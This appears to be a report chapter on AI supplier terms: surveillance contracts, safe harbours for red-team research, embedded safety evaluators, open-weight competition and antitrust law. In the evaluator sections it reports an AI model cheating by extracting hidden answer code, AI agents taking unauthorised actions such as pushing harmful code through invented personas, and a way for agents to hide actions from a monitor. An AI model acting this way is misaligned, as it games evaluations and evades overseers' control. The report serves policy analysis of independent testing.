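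The argument about surveillance is that the law relied on practical limits that AI removes. If a human analyst needed half an hour to study each of the two million people in the example above, the job would take a million hours, or a year's work for about 500 analysts. Few agencies would assign that many analysts to finding protesters, so legislators had little reason to forbid it. A model might do the same work in days, and this could remain lawful because nobody had expected it to be practical.

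Both positions have a weakness. If existing rules already prohibited both uses, as the Pentagon argued, a contract repeating them would have added little restriction, though it would have been harder to change than the department's own policies. Anthropic wanted a vague word such as "mass" to restrict the military, and a disagreement about its meaning during an operation could have been dangerous. A definition based on the number of people watched, with exceptions agreed in advance, would have partly addressed that problem.

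The democratic argument supports the Pentagon's right to buy from someone else, which Lin never questioned, but not Hegseth's attempt to stop private companies from using Claude in work unrelated to the military. The argument is also weaker on surveillance than on weapons, because Congress has not clearly decided whether the military may use AI to assemble files on millions of Americans. Until Congress does, "any lawful use" leaves much of that decision to the Pentagon's lawyers.

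## Terms that govern independent safety testing

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was partly about how reliable Claude is, and its dispute with the Commerce Department about how well Fable 5's safeguards worked. Anthropic supplied much of the evidence on both questions. Other suppliers are in the same position, because a company that restricts a model as dangerous or sells it as safe usually also decides who may examine the model closely enough to dispute that judgment.

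### Contract terms that reach researchers

Anyone with an account can test a commercial model, but the most useful safety tests involve asking for things the supplier forbids. A researcher who wants to know whether a model will write hate speech has to ask for some, which breaks the same rule as a user who wants to post it. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of this research, including attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Developers could close a researcher's account without giving a reason or allowing an appeal.

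"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research, though it says OpenAI was often lax about enforcement. The paper withholds most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't judge whether those suspensions were justified. In the one case it describes, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had found that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". That finding threatened Midjourney's business and had little to do with public danger.

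Clauses aimed at competitors can also restrict safety researchers. Suppose a team trains a small classifier to sort a model's refusals from its other replies, using the model's answers as training data. SpaceXSI's business terms forbid this unless the order form allows it. OpenAI makes an exception for classifiers, but only until the team shares the tool with other researchers. After that, the team would have to argue that it doesn't compete with OpenAI. Anthropic's non-compete clause doesn't mention testing, although the company said it would let OpenAI keep using Claude for benchmarking and safety evaluation. A ban on reverse engineering, like the one in Nvidia's CUDA licence, could also apply to a team that tried to work out how a safety classifier makes its decisions.

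The measures against distillation have probably made independent safety testing harder. Safety researchers and distillers both send thousands of similar requests, and both may try to expose a model's hidden reasoning. Anthropic's stricter checks on security-research accounts therefore affect both groups.

### A test that ends early

Suppose a university team wants to know how often a model helps people make weapons. The team writes 3,000 varied requests, but after the model refuses the first 300, the supplier's automated system closes the team's account.

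After 300 refusals, the team can say with 95% confidence only that the model fails on fewer than about 1% of such requests (3/300). With 3,000 refusals, that limit would have been about 0.1%. This difference matters for a model with millions of users, but a larger test also looks more like an attack. The team also can't repeat its test on the next version of the model, and its members may have needed the same account for other research.

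The team could appeal, if the supplier has an appeals process. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues found evidence of one at only three of seven developers: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. The team could also apply to a researcher access programme, but developers often didn't tell applicants that they had been rejected. Or it could switch to an open-weight model, but then it wouldn't be studying the model it set out to test.

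The supplier may have had good reason to close the account, since it saw 300 requests for help with weapons from it and had no way to know who was asking. But even after the university explains, nothing obliges the supplier to reopen the account.

### The safe harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers voluntarily make two promises, adapted from those that software companies make to people who report security flaws. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith. Without it, a developer could try to sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to computers, or under a section of US copyright law on getting round technical locks. OpenAI had already argued in its copyright case with the *New York Times* that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

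In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), and leave other people's data alone. The promise would not cover crimes, which a company cannot excuse.

The second promise, a technical safe harbour, protects researchers' accounts from suspension. A developer could let universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance and give them access keys, while holding those institutions responsible for any misuse. Or it could review suspensions afterwards and reinstate researchers it had wrongly penalised. The developer would also promise not to limit research "on the basis that it may be against the interests of our company".

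In the example above, the legal promise would protect the team from a lawsuit, but only the technical one would get its account back.

Who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith matters more than the details of a safe harbour. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic had safe harbours for traditional security research but reserved "final and sole discretion" to judge good faith. A supplier with that discretion could withdraw protection from a researcher whose findings it disliked.

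The paper's descriptions of researchers' fears came from informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues, who would benefit from the proposed change. The authors acknowledged that the sample was skewed, partly because it left out anyone the terms had deterred from doing such research at all.

### Adoption since 2024

OpenAI adopted part of the proposal after reading an early draft. It extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

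In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that helps others receive and reward reports of security flaws, published a ready-made safe harbour for AI research. According to CyberScoop, it is meant to cover AI safety as well as security. Organisations that adopt it promise to take no legal action against researchers, to grant them limited exemptions from the terms of service and to support them if somebody else sues. The announcement included no promise to keep researchers' accounts open, so the safe harbour is closer to the legal half of the 2024 proposal.

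None of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX appears to have announced that it has adopted this framework. HackerOne lists Anthropic as a customer, but that doesn't mean Anthropic has adopted it. OpenAI's 2024 change therefore remains the clearest adoption by any of the four.

### Early and less restricted access

Suppliers offer selected evaluators much more access than a public account provides. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) says OpenAI gave it the finished model, a version without safeguards and the model's full reasoning.

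METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one example, Sol extracted hidden code that revealed a task's answer. With cheating counted as failure, METR estimated that Sol could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 11 hours. That task length rose above 270 hours if cheating counted as success, and METR considered neither estimate reliable.

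Even with this access, METR could not tell from such a test whether a new model that cheated less had improved or had learned to hide its cheating. METR wrote that distinguishing the two "requires deep access to internal systems". This is the main argument for embedding evaluators inside the company, where they can examine training records and the systems that monitor a model's behaviour.

### Who can hold back a report

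OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on Sol. METR says both sides understood the review as a check for confidential information, and that METR changed no conclusions because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces extracts from contracts with outside evaluators. Evaluators need written approval before they publish, and anything they learn from using an unreleased model is confidential. A model counts as unreleased if it has not launched by the planned publication date, so launching it removes that reason for secrecy. A worrying result about a model that OpenAI used internally and never released could stay confidential for much longer.

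OpenAI also offers to pay its evaluators and never makes payment depend on a particular result. METR declines payment but accepts free use of models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

METR obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of the AI systems that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. None of the four could veto the public report, but they could redact their own non-public information, and each could have left the study without METR telling anyone. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement about which redactions to challenge, and that it sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither firmly established nor very relevant.

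METR has still criticised suppliers. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this (METR, 2026). Anthropic had shown METR five passages that it removed from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. An evaluator that cooperates with a supplier can evidently still give it a bad review, but outsiders can't tell how many criticisms the evaluator decided not to make.

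### Government testers

A supplier can decide whether to give the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, early access to its models, but not who works there, because both are public bodies.

| | METR | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | the supplier, unless METR tests a public model by itself | the UK government, but the supplier decides on early access | the US government, but early access is generally voluntary |
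| What it has seen | unreleased models, full reasoning, internal documents | unreleased models, versions with fewer safeguards, security information | an early version of ChatGPT Agent, Fable 5's safeguards |
| Who may delay publication | the supplier, to an extent that varies by contract | apparently not public | apparently not public |

Suppliers gain from this testing. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using. The complete attack worked about half the time. According to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, and AISI sent the company more than a dozen reports on ways to misuse its models for biology.

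A voluntary arrangement can also lapse without explanation. Ticong (2026), citing a *Financial Times* report, writes in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Anthropic was then offering the model only to selected American organisations. That restriction doesn't fully explain the decision, because AISI had tested Mythos 5, which Anthropic had offered on similar terms.

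Weeks earlier, AISI had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in its cyber tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a real open-source project by using invented people to win over its maintainer. The timing fits two explanations. Anthropic may have wanted to avoid another embarrassing report, or it may have wanted safer test conditions first, since AISI had given the agents internet access and Anthropic had paused some outside cyber tests after the incident.

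### The promises of September 2026

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company. He said they should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched the pledge and promised "employee-like access".

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still negotiating for strict control over publication. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

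Ten days later Anthropic announced terms with METR that come fairly close to its promise. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing the redacted material.

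Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish. Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which evaluators objected to significant commercial ties of this kind. Their objection is reasonable, because Accenture could lose other business by publishing a damaging report.

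OpenAI had tried embedding during the summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. Among other flaws, the researchers found a way for an agent to hide hundreds of its actions. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public got a broad summary with redactions that the evaluators weren't allowed to point out.

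On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. The table is based on *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi that quotes the announcements at length.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | six people for four months |
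| METR | misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | one training run, with a second assessment not yet settled |
| Transluce | the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | six weeks, and no publication of results on internal models |
| Goodfire | what happens inside models during training | mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

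Assessors get useful access, but less than an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to staff (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone OpenAI hasn't approved. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect its intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Apollo's own announcement contains these terms.

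Apollo's publication rights are stronger. OpenAI may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. However, Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. If an engineer mentions a skipped safety check, Apollo can investigate, but it may be unable to prove the check was skipped without documents.

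OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers who worked closely with outside evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". He has an obvious grievance, but the published terms support his criticism on access. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also linked the programme to the White House accord. That accord calls for independent assessment but is easier to satisfy than Altman's pledge.

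Google took part in METR's study of internal systems, but neither Google nor SpaceX appears to have announced embedded evaluators. Unless a law requires an audit, a supplier does not have to invite any evaluators.

### Which reasons a safe harbour would answer

Suppliers worry that attackers will pose as researchers, or will use a published bypass before anyone has fixed it. A safe harbour addresses much of this, because the delay before publication gives the supplier time to fix the bypass, and someone who used the model to attack a hospital would lose all protection. It is harder to tell researchers from attackers as requests come in. But Anthropic aims to vet applicants for Defense Access to its cyber programme within two days, so vetting university teams in advance looks feasible.

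Outside testing can also leak a supplier's confidential information. An evaluator who has read OpenAI's training code could take what they learned to a competitor, and security at a small nonprofit may be weaker than at the supplier. Attackers stole one of METR's API keys in 2026, although the key gave access only to public models and METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A safe harbour would not prevent leaks, because it protects people who test models already on sale. Suppliers have discussed having staff watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from being embedded at two companies at once. Both measures would reduce leaks, but an employee might be less candid with an evaluator if a colleague were watching.

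Neither protecting secrets nor checking accuracy justifies control over an evaluator's conclusions. Anthropic's agreement with METR protects secrets through narrow redactions, which suggests that OpenAI did not need the broader approval right it held in June to protect its own. OpenAI also says it reviews reports for accuracy, but METR dealt with accuracy in its study of the four companies by sending them a draft a week before publication and correcting minor errors.

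Anthropic defends its right to approve new evaluators' reports by saying that these evaluators need time to learn how its models work. Their inexperience might justify a longer comment period for SecureBio, and details of biological weapons might need permanent redaction. But inexperience is a weaker reason for letting Anthropic decide whether a critical report is published at all.

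## How competition, disclosure rules and law constrain suppliers' terms

A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can usually find another supplier faster than a court or regulator could help. How useful this option is depends on how good the other models are and how much it costs to switch.

### How good the alternatives are

Open-weight models limit suppliers' power most directly, because nobody can withdraw a model that a customer has already downloaded. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far they lagged behind proprietary models on 3 December 2026, by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on a benchmark index. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so the best open-weight model available to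 a company that won't use Chinese models is about three months further behind.

The lag has not shrunk steadily. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true lag longer.

Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, put the gap at about 4.4 months in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Mozilla promotes open models, but its estimate is less favourable to them than Raschka's. Mozilla's figure applies to models running in large data centres, and few customers could run the best ones themselves. Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla describes a set-up with at least 64 accelerators. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below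 the leader.

A customer who leaves OpenAI for an open-weight model will usually rent it from a hosting company and accept that company's terms. But several companies can host the same model, so the customer can change hosts without changing models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that one host, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, about twice what OpenAI's API processed at the end of March. They also think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

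Many companies already have an alternative to closed models. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla's finding that 73% of large enterprises use closed models and 57% use open ones, so at least 30% use both. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to hundreds of models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 were open-weight, but suppliers of closed models took 96% of the revenue there between May and September 2025. These two figures are almost a year apart, but they suggest that customers use cheap open models for bulk work and pay for closed ones where quality matters most.

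### When leaving pays

In a hypothetical case, a supplier raises an application company's bill from $100,000 to $120,000 a month. Another model is available at the old price, but testing it and rewriting the company's software would cost $60,000. If the new model is just as good, the company recovers that cost in three months. If it is slightly worse and the company loses $15,000 a month in sales, it recovers the cost in a year. If the company loses $20,000 a month or more, it never recovers the cost.

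A supplier can impose a burden on its customers roughly equal to the cost of switching suppliers plus the value of its model's lead over the next-best one. That lead is worth very little to a company that summarises documents, but a bank's security team may value it highly because the team wants to find flaws before an attacker with an older model does.

Closed suppliers also compete with one another, but there are few of them. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) cites a Menlo Ventures estimate that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on models at the end of 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. When OpenAI announced that it would leave Cursor, Anthropic offered the coding tool more capacity. But all three suppliers restrict the use of their models to build competing ones. A toolmaker that all three considered a competitor would have to rely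 on smaller developers and open-weight models.

### When a refused buyer goes to a laxer seller

The same alternatives let customers escape terms that protect the public. The UK's AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. On AISI's narrower tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched what Claude Opus 4.6 could do in February. AISI also found the open models' safeguards easy to bypass. If Anthropic turns away a would-be attacker, it probably delays that person by a few months, or less if another closed supplier has weaker checks.

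A delay of that length is still worth having if defenders repair their software in that time. But a supplier's refusal protects people only temporarily, however well the supplier enforces it.

Strict terms can also drive away honest customers. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini explain that their security company, Hacktron, tests open-weight models because the government may restrict a frontier model, or its developer may quietly limit the model's help with security work. They asked eight models to find 15 known flaws in a small web application, and the open ones narrowly trailed the best frontier models, though this was one company's test on one application. If strict terms lead a security firm to switch to a model on its own servers, the original supplier can no longer see the firm's requests or notice misuse.

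Competition also rewards suppliers for loosening safeguards, even useful ones. When a safety classifier wrongly blocks a request, the customer loses time and has good reason to complain. Customers have much less reason to complain when the classifier misses an attack, because the harm falls on other people. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the danger as a race to the bottom, in which developers neglect safety to get ahead of their competitors. Suppliers could address this by agreeing on minimum conditions, but competition law restricts such agreements.

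### American law on refusing a rival

American law lets most companies choose their customers, and even a monopolist may usually refuse to supply a competitor. The Supreme Court has made a few exceptions, including in *Otter Tail* (1973), where a power company had refused to sell wholesale electricity to towns that wanted to run their own networks. The company said it needed its lines for its own customers, but according to the U.S. Department of Justice, the Court found no engineering obstacle and concluded that the company had refused solely to protect its monopoly.

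*Aspen Skiing* (1985) concerned a company that ran three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado. For years it had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, but it ended this and refused to sell lift tickets to its rival, even at full price. Skiers liked the joint ticket, and the company had made money from it. The Court took the withdrawal as a sign that the company was willing to lose income for a while to weaken a competitor.

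The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed this exception in *Verizon Communications, Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), a case about a telephone company that had given competitors poor access to its network. The Court described *Aspen Skiing* as "at or near the outer boundary" of what the law forbids. A telecommunications law had forced Verizon to share its network, and nobody alleged that it had ever dealt with these competitors voluntarily, so the Court could not infer from its past conduct why it was now treating them badly.

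Under what remains of the exception, a seller may be breaking the law if it ends a profitable relationship with a competitor in order to destroy competition, and gains or keeps monopoly power as a result (Collins 2014, notes for a Yale Law School course).

### EU law from Bronner to Android Auto

EU law forbids dominant companies from abusing their position. In *Bronner* (1998), a small Austrian newspaper publisher wanted a much larger rival to deliver its paper through the rival's home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice held that a refusal would be abusive only if it was likely to eliminate all competition from the smaller publisher, had no objective justification, and concerned a service with no actual or potential substitute. The smaller publisher could sell its paper by post and in shops, so the refusal did not meet that standard.

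In 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it easier to show that some dominant digital platforms had acted abusively by refusing access. Enel X had asked Google to make JuicePass, an app for finding and reserving charging points, work with Android Auto, which displays phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, and the Italian competition authority fined it more than €102 million, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that a dominant undertaking’s refusal to ensure that its platform* (2025). Drivers could still use JuicePass on their phones, so Google's platform wasn't indispensable. The Court held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) that the refusal could still be abusive, because access would make the app more attractive.

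Google had built Android Auto for other companies' apps, whereas the Austrian publisher in *Bronner* had built its network for itself. Tech Policy Press' *Interoperability in the EU* quotes the Court's adviser, Advocate General Medina, giving this difference as a main reason not to apply the older test. An Italian appeal court has since upheld the decision against Google, according to Conventus Law's *The Administrative Court of Appeal has confirmed the AGCM’s decision*.

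### Whether a coding tool could use these laws

Cursor's situation resembled *Aspen Skiing* in that OpenAI had supplied the company for nearly four years and was prepared to give up that income once a competitor owned Cursor. But to win, Cursor would also have had to prove that OpenAI had monopoly power or was close to getting it, and American courts rarely find this when a company has less than half the market. Menlo Ventures put OpenAI's share at 27%, while the Andreessen Horowitz survey of large companies put it at about 56%. The two sides would have argued over which figure measured the relevant market.

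OpenAI could also have offered an explanation other than harming competition, since Elon Musk had admitted under oath that xAI trained models on OpenAI's outputs. OpenAI's refusal to supply Astra would have been even harder to challenge because it had never sold Astra to Cursor. As with Verizon, a judge might have seen no past dealing from which to infer a motive.

Anthropic gave Windsurf much the same reason as Otter Tail gave the towns, that it needed its limited capacity for other customers. The argument failed for Otter Tail, a monopolist that faced no technical obstacle, but it would be stronger for Anthropic, which was short of computing power and was one of several suppliers. Anthropic also kept supplying Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which makes it hard to claim that it wanted to destroy competition among coding tools.

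A toolmaker would have a better chance in the EU if it could prove that its supplier was dominant. AI developers sell API access so that other companies can build on their models, which makes an API more like Android Auto than a private delivery network. A tool may work without a particular model but attract fewer programmers, just as JuicePass worked without a car screen but appealed to fewer drivers. The supplier could reply that its terms had never opened the API to competitors, and that it spends computing power on every response, whereas Google mostly had to write new software once.

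Proving dominance would still be the main obstacle. EU courts usually presume it when a company has half the market, and they seldom find it below 40%. Anthropic had about 32% of business use in mid-2025, when it cut Windsurf off, and 40% of spending by the end of that year. The toolmaker would also need to show a real rather than theoretical effect on competition, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains. Cursor would struggle to do so, since OpenAI never carried out the cutoff.

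### Safety as a defence

Under the Android Auto judgment, a company may refuse access if it would compromise the platform's security or integrity. Clifford Chance's *The Android Auto Judgment of the EU Court of Justice* (2025) adds technical impossibility as a possible reason. Without such a reason, the company may have to build the missing connection, though it can charge an appropriate price. It should also reply to the request, because silence may count as a sign that it has no good reason to refuse.

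This defence would probably cover action against a customer who tried to break into OpenAI's servers, but it is less clear whether it covers action against one who might use a model to harm other people. In *Hilti* (1991), a maker of nail guns said it had restricted supplies to customers using competitors' nails because those nails were dangerous. An EU court said a dominant company shouldn't itself act to remove products it considers unsafe, because public authorities exist to do that. A model developer could argue that it is controlling its own product and that few authorities yet regulate such models. The argument would be weaker if the developer refused only customers who competed with it.

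In the US, a supplier that turns away a risky customer is in a much safer legal position than three suppliers that agree to do so. A genuine safety reason would help the single supplier rebut the claim that it wanted to destroy competition, but it helps much less when competitors act together. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers had agreed not to discuss prices with clients before being chosen, and argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous.

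No court appears to have decided whether a model developer may cut off a rival's tool. The closest major case is the 2025 suit in which Musk's companies X and xAI accused Apple and OpenAI of conspiring to monopolise the markets for smartphones and AI chatbots. It concerns ChatGPT's place on Apple's devices, not a refusal to supply models. In November 2025 a federal judge in Texas, Mark Pittman, let the suit proceed but stressed that he had not judged its merits, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Apple and OpenAI must face X Corp’s lawsuit for now* (2025).

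Apple settled in September 2026 on undisclosed terms, and the claims against OpenAI are due to go before a jury in March 2027, according to Boursorama's *OpenAI fait appel à un avocat spécialisé dans le contentieux*. OpenAI has asked the judge to end the case. Musk's companies replied that a jury should decide whether the deal was exclusive and how far it shut out competitors, according to Koenig's *X Says OpenAI Can't Nix IPhone Placement Antitrust Case* (2026). If the trial goes ahead, the jury may have to decide how large the chatbot market is and how much power OpenAI has in it. A toolmaker cut off by OpenAI would face similar questions.

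### A ban on unreasonable discrimination

Brookings considers current American law nearly useless to toolmakers and supports a proposal from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group at Vanderbilt University. The proposal would let developers keep selling applications that compete with those of their customers, but would bar them from unreasonably discriminating between customers in similar situations. Brookings discloses donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which don't all have the same interest in the proposal.

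Anthropic's treatment of Musk's companies would be a good test of the rule. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through Cursor to speed up its development. By August Anthropic had leased a data centre from xAI's owner, SpaceX, and was promising more computing power for Claude in Cursor, which SpaceX had just bought. A regulator applying the rule could ask Anthropic what else had changed. Anthropic might have a good answer, such as a new promise not to train on Claude's outputs, but nobody can currently require it to answer.

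The rule's effect would depend on how "similar" and "unreasonably" are interpreted. If ownership by a competitor counts as a relevant difference, Anthropic could still have cut off Windsurf once OpenAI bought it. Otherwise, OpenAI would have had to keep supplying a company whose owner had admitted breaking its terms. The best version would probably let suppliers consider a customer's conduct and specific risks, but not the mere fact that it competes with them.

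One objection is that the rule could delay urgent action. A supplier that sees signs of an attack can't spend weeks checking whether it has treated every similar customer the same way. The law could let the supplier suspend the account immediately and explain why afterwards.

Price is harder to regulate, because a developer could offer every toolmaker the same terms but charge so much that none could match the price of the developer's own tool. To prevent this, a regulator would have to go much further than a simple ban on discrimination. It would have to compare the API price with what the developer effectively charges itself, and would soon be deciding what a fair price was.

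In *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Barnett (2026) makes a broader case against acting early. He argues that AI developers usually work with several large technology companies, which limits the danger of foreclosure, and that technology markets often replace their leaders, as when the iPhone displaced Nokia and BlackBerry. He is writing about cloud companies' partnerships with developers, but his argument also applies to suppliers' terms. Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI in Menlo Ventures' estimates, which supports his second point. However, a toolmaker may be no better off under a new leader whose non-compete clause is the same or stricter.

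Brookings accepts that cutting off a rival might not work while the rival can switch to other models that are nearly as good. That makes the proposal less urgent, although a small company may not survive the months it takes to switch. The proposal would need a new law, perhaps modelled on the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a 2022 bill on large online platforms. Brookings doesn't expect Congress to pass such a law soon.

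### EU rules on changing suppliers

The EU's Data Act makes it easier to leave a cloud provider. The Next Web reports that since September 2025 customers have been able to switch on two months' notice and move their data and other assets within 30 days. From January 2027 the old provider can't charge them for switching. Nobody has yet ruled on whether access to a model through an API counts as a cloud service under the Act.

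Even if it does, the Act may not help much. A company that leaves Claude can take its stored conversations and instructions, but not the model. Most of the cost of switching comes from testing a replacement and rewriting prompts that worked well with Claude, and a right to move data doesn't reduce that.

It also doesn't protect a customer whose supplier decides to leave. The simplest fix would be to make suppliers give two months' notice too, with an exception for customers who are doing serious harm. Windsurf, which got less than a week, would have gained a lot from such a rule. OpenAI gave Cursor about two and a half months, which would have met the requirement.

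### What suppliers have to disclose

Four American states have passed laws on frontier AI, which Tam summarises, and the EU has its AI Act. These laws mostly concern the dangers of models and contain little about how suppliers treat customers. Connecticut's law is narrower and focuses on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. The table compares the other laws.

| Law | When it applies | What it requires | What it reveals about access conditions |
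|---|---|---|---|
| California | since January 2026 | publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | general restrictions on the use of a new model |
| New York | from January 2027 | publish safety plans and report serious incidents | little directly |
| Illinois | audits from 2028 | have an independent auditor check compliance every year | little directly |
| EU AI Act | general-purpose models since August 2025 | keep technical documentation, plus testing and incident reports for models that pose a systemic risk | the acceptable use policy |

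Under the AI Act, a developer must include its acceptable use policy in the documentation that regulators can request. DLA Piper's *Can GenAI providers bear antitrust liability under EU law?* (2026) notes an exception for open-source models that pose no systemic risk. Most large suppliers already publish these policies on their websites, so regulators learn little from the requirement. The documentation would be more useful if it also covered how often a supplier enforced each rule and against whom.

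None of the duties that Tam lists for the four states would require a supplier to tell a customer why it was refused, and the AI Act doesn't appear to either. A security firm that Anthropic rejects can read Anthropic's safety framework, its usage policy and eventually perhaps an auditor's summary without learning why it was rejected. An auditor may confirm that Anthropic follows its own framework without checking whether it treats competing firms equally.

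A 2019 EU regulation required online marketplaces and app stores to give business users a statement of reasons when they suspended or removed them, and usually 30 days' notice before removing them altogether. A similar duty would be awkward for a model supplier that had detected an attacker, because a detailed explanation could help the attacker avoid detection next time. The supplier could instead give the customer a general reason and send the details to a regulator. The regulator could then compare the reasons given to different customers, which would also make a ban on discrimination easier to enforce.

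The law can also lead suppliers to add conditions. DLA Piper advises developers to forbid anti-competitive uses in their acceptable use policies, because the EU can hold a company liable if it knowingly helps others run a cartel. A ban on using a model to fix prices would protect both the public and the developer's legal position.

### Antitrust exemptions for safety cooperation

Suppliers that compete on safety terms might each prefer stricter terms if the others adopted them too. Felstead lists ways they could cooperate, including testing one another's models, sharing incident reports, pooling computing power for safety work and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. He argues that even a small risk of an antitrust case may deter them from cooperating, and proposes new guidance and legal safe harbours. In 2024, Anthropic asked for official guidance on safety cooperation.

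Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC and dissented from part of its report on cloud partnerships, is suspicious of such requests. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said in September 2026, as quoted by Mondaq, using business slang for creating barriers to competitors. His predecessor, Lina Khan, said existing laws covered dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that companies don't need an exemption for genuine safety work because the law doesn't forbid it.

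Some evidence supports Kanter's view. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025 without an exemption. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks if they left out prices, costs and business plans. Stanley Woodward, who now runs the antitrust division, cited that statement and offered to meet any developer with a concern.

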